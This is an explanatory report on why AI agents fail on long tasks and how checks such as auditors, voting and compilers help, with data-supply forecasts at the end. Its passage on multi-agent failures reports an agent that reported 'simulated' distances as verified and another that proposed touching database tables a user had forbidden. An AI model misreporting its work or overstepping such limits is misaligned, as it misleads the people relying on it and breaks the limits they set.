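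Across each row of the table, the number of steps an agent can complete falls sharply as the required success rate rises. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, an agent can do 693 steps if it has to succeed half of the time, but only 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time. The columns are more encouraging, because each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer. Raising step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% is such a cut, but it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it would hardly show on a test of single steps.

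Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue from this that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They calculated the step accuracy an agent would need to keep doubling its 50% horizon, the number of steps it can complete half the time. For that horizon to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gain needed shrinks from 21 percentage points to 2, even though the task length doubles each time.

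The formula doesn't show whether error rates will keep halving or how much compute each halving would take. If the step error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss in pretraining, ten times the compute would cut it by about a third and lengthen the horizon by about half. Doubling the horizon would take nearly 50 times the compute. But estimates by Whitfill and colleagues imply that each doubling has taken only about four times the effective compute, so the errors that ruin tasks must have become rarer much faster than errors in predicting text. The compounding argument doesn't explain this faster decline or give any reason to expect it to continue.

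### Ord's half-life model

Real software work does not divide neatly into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured length in the minutes that a skilled person would need, and assumed that an agent's hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given that none has occurred so far. With a constant hazard rate, success decays as a radioactive substance does:

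$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t, and h is the half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and an equal amount on Tuesday. Six ten-minute pieces carry the same total risk as one hour-long piece, so how the task is divided doesn't matter. In this model, GPT-4, with its 4-minute horizon, had a 16% chance of making a fatal error in each minute of human work, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0.1% chance.

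Ord drew these curves over METR's 2025 results for six agents and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, even though METR's have two adjustable parameters and these have only one. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

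People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. They may have been better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, or the participants may have differed in skill, with the strongest ones keeping the average up.

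Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

At 80% reliability, the fraction is 0.223/0.693, or 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. At 99%, it is 0.01005/0.693, or 0.0145, which is about 1/69. An agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

This limit is less severe if the hazard rate keeps halving, because the horizon at every success rate then doubles at the same pace. The 99% horizon, now 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, would reach the present 50% horizon after log₂(1/0.0145), or 6.1, doublings. That would take 22 months at the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, which was one doubling every 3.6 months.

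| Required success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed to reach today's 50% horizon | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

Each extra "nine" of reliability beyond 99% (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 3.3 doublings, or a year at the recent pace and almost two years at the older pace.

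Some evidence suggests that horizons at different success rates grow at similar rates. A later version of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%. Nobody has checked this at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at 99%.

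### Tasks that a model can never do

Under the formula, failures are random, so a model that fails a task might succeed on another attempt. But a model may be unable to do some tasks however often it tries. If this is true of 5% of tasks at every length, the success rate is 0.95 × pⁿ. That can't exceed 95%, even if the model makes no errors on the other tasks, so the model has no 99% horizon.

METR's results show that much failure is of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, eight runs would have had the same result on fewer than 1% of tasks. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. A model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83%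 of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Running the agent again does not help with tasks it always fails. It is more reliable than its average on tasks it always completes, and a user who can recognise those tasks in advance can already delegate them. It is unclear how reliable the agent is on these tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would still succeed in all eight runs 43% of the time, so METR's data cannot distinguish a 90% success rate from a 99% one.

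pⁿ also underestimates success on long tasks when error rates differ between tasks. An agent with a 1% error rate per step on every task completes 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks. If it instead never errs on half of the tasks and has a 2% error rate on the other half, the average is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks and 50% of 500-step tasks.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that, at high success rates, hard tasks of a given length shorten the time horizon more than easy ones lengthen it, and that METR's 80% horizons are therefore about ten times too long. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, which already captures part of this effect, so a tenfold correction may be too large. Moss adds that this correction would shift forecasts by a year at most, which agrees with the arithmetic above, since a factor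 of ten is 3.3 doublings.

### Errors that an agent can repair

An agent can still fix most programming mistakes after making them. If it misspells a function name, for example, the program stops with an error message, and the agent reads the message and corrects the name. If an agent with a step accuracy of 99% repairs 90% of its errors, only a tenth of them remain fatal, so it does as well as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs nothing. Its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. In general, repairing a share r of errors multiplies the horizon by 1/(1 − r). Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, but this adds few errors when only one step in a hundred needs repairing.

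Checking work in stages helps even more. An agent with 99% step accuracy has about one chance in a thousand of getting through 690 steps without an error. If it could check only the finished product, it would need about a thousand attempts on average. Suppose instead that the task is divided into ten stages of 69 steps, with a perfect test at the end of each. Each stage succeeds half of the time, so the agent needs two attempts per stage on average, and the whole task takes about twice as many steps as an error-free run. With stages of a fixed size, the total work grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially.

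This calculation depends on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that a fresh attempt can succeed where the last one failed, which is untrue of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed. The second is that the test catches every error. But the agent repairing the web shop might misunderstand how tax applies to refunds and write tests based on the same misunderstanding, which would pass despite the error. If no available check can reveal 2% of an agent's errors, then catching all the rest would let it complete tasks at most 50 times as long with the same success rate.

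The structure of a task also affects how many errors a model can recover from. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success on its controlled tasks fell geometrically with length, as pⁿ predicts. It fell fastest on a task in which one early wrong edit made every later step wrong, however well the model reasoned afterwards.

### Whether the hazard rate stays constant

The half-life model no longer fits METR's results well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons are about 71 and 719 minutes, a ratio of 0.10.

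Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had convinced him that a Weibull curve describes agents better:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The reanalysis put κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. κ had changed little as AI models improved, so the progress came from a lower hazard rate throughout the task. When κ is below 1, the success rate is higher than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and lower on shorter ones.

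Estimates of high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. The next table applies three curves to Opus 4.6, all with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With a κ of 0.49, the Weibull curve also matches METR's logistic curve at 80%. The last column assumes that each curve keeps its shape while horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks | Time until 99% success on 12-hour tasks |
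|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 hours 51 minutes | 10 minutes | 6% | 22 months |
| METR's logistic curve | 71 minutes | 20 seconds | 30% | 40 months |
| Weibull curve | 71 minutes | 8 seconds | 26% | 45 months |

So the delay before agents become 99% reliable could be about twice as long as the half-life model implies. But the horizons of a few seconds are extrapolations that depend heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to about 0.23 times the 50% horizon, much closer to the half-life model's ratio. The logistic formula then gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes instead of 20 seconds. The 99% estimate therefore changes greatly depending on whether those failures were real mistakes by the model or came from faults in the tasks.

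The existing data are not enough to choose between the curves. When METR predicted each model's results on task families left out of the fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as the logistic one. In the reanalysis that Ord relied on, the logistic curve fitted slightly better, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

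A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk of failure doesn't fall during any single task, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. The agent described earlier, which never errs on half of its tasks and has a 2% error rate on the others, shows how. Its average hazard rate at the start is 1%. By step 100, most of the attempts that haven't failed are on tasks where it never errs, so the average has fallen to about 0.2%, although the hazard rate on each task is unchanged. A real fall in risk while an agent worked would be encouraging, because an agent that had started well would then probably finish.

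Zhao proved that a logistic horizon curve with a slope below 1, like that of Opus 4.6, is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. In one simulation, tasks differed in difficulty but the hazard rate was constant within each one. A Weibull curve fitted to the results still had a κ of 0.53, which looks like a steep decline in the hazard rate.

Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. If the hazard rate is constant, a model succeeds on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as on a single run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the model succeeds on both short runs more often than on the long one, because the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first. Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data and found no sign of a falling hazard rate for any model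 in the main analyses. In the older data release, runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard rate for all five of the strongest models.

The evidence for a rising hazard rate is weaker in the newer release. Zhao found it for three of the five strong models that could be tested in the same way, but for none of ten models when using all pairs of runs and only tasks with measured human times. The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a long task resembles a one-hour task, which cannot be tested with METR's data. Tasks might instead get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

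A hazard rate that rises during a task would slow progress but not stop it. Zhao's median estimate for the newer release implies that halving the hazard rate makes the tasks a model can complete about 1.6 times longer, rather than twice as long. Horizons would still grow exponentially if the hazard rate kept halving from model to model.

### When compounding errors impose a ceiling

If fatal errors keep getting rarer, compounding delays reliable performance on long tasks but doesn't prevent it. Task length has a fixed limit only if part of the error rate can't be removed. If that part is ε per step, the longest task an agent can complete with success rate s is about ln(1/s)/ε steps. With one unavoidable fatal error per 10,000 steps, an agent could never do more than about 6,900 steps at 50% success or 100 steps at 99%.

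Undetectable errors create such a floor only if models keep making them at the same rate. If better models misunderstand their instructions less often, for instance, they will also make fewer errors that no test can catch. Similarly, the 5% of tasks that one model can't do limit all later models only if none of them learns to do those tasks.

Even if agents never stopped making errors, they would face a lasting ceiling only if some of those errors kept escaping every check. People fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, according to the research that inspired METR's 99.5% cap. Even at the lower of those rates, they would finish a project of 138 such tasks only about half the time if any one failure ruined it. Yet people complete projects with many thousands of small tasks, because they, their colleagues and their tests catch most of the mistakes.

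People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so requiring a fixed success rate of 80% or 99% can set a higher standard for agents than for people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing agents with people at each task length. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The comparison is still more useful than a fixed threshold to an employer choosing between an agent and a programmer, provided the agent's errors are no harder to find and no more damaging.

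Reliability could already be capped at 95% or 99%, and the steady growth in METR's 50% and 80% horizons is no evidence against this. If a model could never succeed more than 95% of the time on any task, its 50% horizon, METR's main measure, could keep doubling almost as before, but it would have no 99% horizon.

A floor on the error rate would eventually slow the main trend, but with little warning. Suppose an agent starts with a removable error rate of 1% and a floor of 0.01%. Halving the removable errors three times makes tasks 7.5 times longer, close to the factor of 8 expected without a floor. The next three halvings make them 5.3 times longer, the next three 2.1 times, and the three after that only 1.2 times. If the floor were a tenth of today's error rate, the horizon could never grow more than tenfold, yet the doubling time would so far have lengthened only from 3.6 months to about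 4. METR's estimates are too noisy to reveal such a change, so the trend up to November 2026 is good evidence against a ceiling only within about the next three doublings, or roughly a year.

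## What experiments show about failures in long runs

In several controlled experiments, agents made mistakes more often as runs got longer, and they often stuck with a mistake after seeing evidence that it was wrong. Yet in 2026, teams of agents finished projects that would have taken people years. Throughout those projects, programs checked the agents' work, and people planned the work and stepped in when the agents went wrong. This suggests that better checking can help agents complete longer tasks, even without a better model.

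### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain a failure. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The seven models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first.

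Five of the seven models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, more than half of its runs would have been free of mistakes through turn 68. Its average accuracy over the first 15 turns must have been under about 95.5%, so it was getting worse as the runs went on. The measured accuracy of individual turns did decline.

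There were two possible explanations. Models may handle long inputs less well regardless of content, or a model's own mistakes may cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. It could happen because pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

To separate the effect of input length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when the invented answers were all correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which pointed to the length of the input. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted more errors, and because the input was no longer than before, the errors must have caused the extra decline. Larger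 models overcame only the problem of length. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them handle each turn independently. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but telling those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

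The same paper measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions, which shows how far reasoning had reduced mistakes in simple execution by 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

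Self-conditioning is one way the hazard rate could rise during a task. Leading coding agents now use reasoning models, so this form of self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was. But keeping a running total is much simpler than working on a software project, where an early mistake can also remain in the files.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by controlled amounts. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either added steps that no solution could skip, such as an extra permission check, or joined several tasks into one. In more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success rates at first held up or declined gradually as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and robots,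 and later for operating systems and databases.

The compounding formula instead predicts that success falls fastest at the beginning. A gentle decline followed by a steep drop suggests that errors became more frequent, or harder to repair, as tasks grew. This is only an indication, because some increases in task length can add more actions than others.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. In 72.5% of them, the agent misread its surroundings, misunderstood an instruction, planned badly or built on an earlier mistake. In the rest, it made a false assumption, lost information that no longer fitted in the model's input, or overlooked an instruction that was still there. In one example of an overlooked instruction, a user told an agent never to touch the payments tables in a database, and much later the agent proposed deleting an index on them. The researchers compared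 the labels with a person's on 40 runs and found strong agreement, though two human experts agreed less well with each other.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures. Their data are weak evidence for this because the models they compared were all released at about the same time. The experiment cannot show whether the same drop would occur at a greater length in a later model, as the growth in METR's time horizons would suggest.

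*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is a larger study, which tested ten open models on 396 tasks in three fields. The tasks are divided equally among four ranges of how long they take a person. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The next table gives averages for the standard scaffold. The first results column counts only complete successes, and the others give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

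| Human working time | Complete successes, all fields | Software | Web research | Document processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores hardly changed. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

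Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If errors were independent and tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours had four times as many steps, it would have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it solved only 22%. The factor of four is an assumption, and not all stronger models fit the argument. DeepSeek V3 solved 85%, more than the 74% the same calculation predicts.

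Some of the decline may have causes other than accumulated errors. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before it completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that agents persist in their errors, but it could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning.

The second scaffold gave each model a scratchpad for notes and copied the notes into its input on every turn. For all ten models, this either lowered scores on long tasks or made no difference. Writing notes used steps and rereading them used tokens, and runs ended if they reached 120,000 input tokens. A scratchpad might do better with higher limits.

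### Where errors enter and which checks could catch them

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never checked whether its message had reached the right person.

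To find out how common such failures are, the researchers analyzed 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. In most of the sample, the error that led to the failure occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The failure became visible after a further two thirds of the run. The researchers cite a separate analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, which also found that errors occurred early and symptoms appeared late.

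In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported them as verified.

Agents retried or made a new plan in 34 runs, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent got stuck again in a different way. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it leaves out every run in which a repair worked and can't be used to estimate how often agents repair their errors.

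For each run, the study also judged which checks could have detected the error and acted on it.

| Check | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, written before work starts | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the actual files, pages or programs before acting | 43% |
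| A rule that stops a run when it stalls | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. These figures are judgments by Anthropic's Claude, which labelled all the runs. Nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. In the runs that people had already labelled, Claude placed the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

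### Keeping the record outside the agent

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, tested several such checks together. Their system divides the work among three roles, normally all played by the same model:

1. A manager keeps a record of what the task requires, what is finished and what is known. It chooses one subtask and writes down how to tell when it is complete. It cannot touch the computer itself.
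2. An executor carries out the subtask. It starts with an empty history and receives only the original task, the record, the subtask and any relevant earlier reports.
3. An auditor, also starting afresh, inspects the files, screens or test results. It cannot change them, and it does not accept the executor's report as proof.
4. The manager marks as complete only what the auditor has confirmed, and then chooses the next subtask.

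For the web shop, the record might list the double tax charge as fixed and the refund test as still failing. The next executor would work on refunds without reading the earlier attempts. This setup differs from the scratchpad that Khanal and colleagues tried, where the agent wrote its own notes, nobody checked them, and the old history stayed in the input.

The system raised the pass rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix graphical programs and typed commands. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only typed commands, the rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. If the chance of failure per unit of time is constant, the first gain is equivalent to completing tasks three times as long at the same pass rate, and the second to completing tasks 40% longer. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, those gains equal about six months and two months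 of progress.

One WeaveBench task shows what the auditor contributes. The task was to standardize the headings in a document using a word processor. An agent working alone edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. With the three roles, the executor used the word processor as instructed, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file, and the score was 0.89.

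The extra checking uses tokens, but whether the total rises or falls depends on the model and the tasks. Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On 17 game-related tasks it used about three times as many, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 used a third fewer and scored higher than when it worked alone. A stronger model probably needs fewer rounds of repair and wastes less effort on approaches that have already failed.

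Because the same model usually plays all three roles, the auditor may misunderstand the task in the same way as the executor. Ma and colleagues also point out that an auditor can detect a wrong answer but cannot supply a skill the model lacks. Gains were smaller, and sometimes negative, on short analytical tasks where the difficulty lay in a single step.

### Voting on every step

Another remedy is to make each step so small that several agents can do it independently and vote on the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The models compared in the paper could not reliably complete more than a few hundred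 steps on their own.

The MAKER system used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each attempt at a move. The model received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system collected at least three answers per move and accepted one once it led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these often came from faulty reasoning.

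If each answer is correct with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), then the correct answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

The chance of an error-free run is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. At a step accuracy of 99.9%, an agent without voting has almost no chance of making a million correct moves. Requiring a lead of two votes at each step raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. MAKER finished the puzzle without an error.

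This worked because the task met several demanding conditions. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. At every step, the right move was more likely than any wrong one, and two correct answers always looked the same. Errors also had to be largely independent. In a test on 10,000 positions, the model never made an error at the same position in two separate runs. During the full puzzle, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

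Software rarely meets these conditions. Two correct repairs to the web shop may share almost no code, so a program cannot count matching votes without a way to recognize equivalent solutions. Failures also tend to repeat. In METR's data, a model often fails the same task on every attempt, and voting among attempts that share a misunderstanding would confirm the mistake. Voting is also much less efficient with larger steps, because fewer complete answers are correct. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. MAKER is therefore good evidence that compounding errors do not limit the length of every task, but it offers little help with work that nobody has broken into small steps. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, as the MAKER paper acknowledges.

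### Projects that agents worked on for days

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code and the translation took 11 days, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but there is outside evidence that the translation was put to use. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, and he considered this convincing support for Sumner's claim that the tool was already using the translation.

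The Rust compiler and Bun's test suite found many of the errors. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects whole classes of memory mistakes that had caused crashes in the Zig version. The test suite contains about a million checks and is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the new version exactly as it had tested the old one. At least two other agents also checked the code each agent wrote. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have released the same piece of memory twice.

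Sumner directed the work closely. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents began setting aside and discarding one another's unfinished changes. He had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this, and divided the agents among four copies of the project. For most of the 11 days he read their output, looking for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the process that had produced the faulty code instead of correcting the code by hand.

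The second project began in August 2026, when Anthropic set a team of agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from the rules. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, but his proof was written for mathematicians. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents' work took about 11 days. A mathematician already held a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

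Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab and two collaborators built Prove2Me, a platform where agents working on a mathematical proof shared a record that served the same purpose as the manager's record in LongHorizon-Harness. The platform kept a tree of mathematical statements and tracked which ones depended on which. Agents could work on different branches and search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. DAPLab (2026) reports that the finished proof had 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines.

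Lean rejected faulty proofs, so the only consequence of a failed attempt was having to try again. Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, however, so a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem. According to Anthropic, the run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem. Human direction was light for a project of this size. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) says that a single researcher oversaw dozens of agents.

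In October, the company Axiom Math completed a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. According to Scientific American, the full proof runs to some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, though some put it closer to 10,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by company staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The agents also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

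All three projects would have taken people far longer than Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon of 12 hours. But the agents in METR's tests work alone, and no agent here had to complete a year of work in one unbroken attempt. The checks divided each project into thousands of short pieces, and an agent could retry each piece until it passed. The models were also newer than those in most of the failure experiments, and companies have little reason to publicize projects they abandon. The three successes therefore show that such work is possible, but not how often it succeeds or how much the checks contributed.

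In each project, the agents also had finished human work to follow, either a working program or a published proof. They could use it to see what the result had to do and to get ideas for dividing the job. New software usually has no such example, so people have to decide what it should do and write tests for it before any program can detect the agents' mistakes.

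## The supply of human-written text and code

Models learn to program from human-written code and text, and developers have enlarged training sets far faster than people add text to the web. If that continues, training sets will eventually include all the usable public text, and pretraining will need another source of improvement. Forecasters have pushed the expected date later as developers learned to get more from the same text. Models can also get better at coding through reinforcement learning, which depends much less on human text.

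### When the text would run out

The best-known forecast is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that language models will use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. All three figures are uncertain, so they repeated the calculation with many plausible values and got a median of 510 trillion.

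They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, so they multiplied the stock by up to five to account for this. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives 306 trillion. The 300 trillion figure therefore includes repetition, and the distinct text behind it is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

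Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expected web text to grow by no more than 10% a year. In their median projection, training sets would become as large as the supply of available text in 2028. This would happen sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text, which costs more in training but makes the finished model cheaper to run.

An earlier version of the forecast was too pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They later raised their estimate of the stock fivefold because carefully filtered web text turned out to train better models than collections of books and papers, and by another factor of two to five because repeating text during training turned out to do little harm.

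Training sets have also grown more slowly than the 2024 forecast assumed. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the largest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 30 trillion, plus 3.55 trillion in a later stage. Training sets have thus grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2024, and almost not at all since 2025. From 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028 at 2.4-fold growth a year, but only in late 2031 at 1.5-fold. The leading American companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the largest ones may be bigger than these.

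### How much code there is

Code is much scarcer than text. The largest open collection of code for training models is The Stack v2, which the BigCode research collaboration built mainly from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code. It has more than 3 billion files in over 600 programming languages, according to *Cracks in The Stack* (2025). *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) gives its size as 67.5 terabytes and about 900 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, 67.5 terabytes would hold about 17 trillion tokens, so the 900 billion must be what was left after removing duplicates and poor files, about 5% of the total. Those 900 billion tokens would make up only 3% of a training run of 30 trillion tokens.

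Duplicate code is common because programmers copy one another's projects and solve the same problems. Microsoft AI found that different people had independently written many near-identical answers to well-known programming exercises, and it kept only a few from each group.

Licenses reduce the supply further. The first version of The Stack included only code under permissive licenses, which allow reuse with few conditions. Its creators had to remove files under three licenses they had wrongly classed as permissive (*The Stack*, 2022). According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the second version also included files with no license, and programmers could have their code removed.

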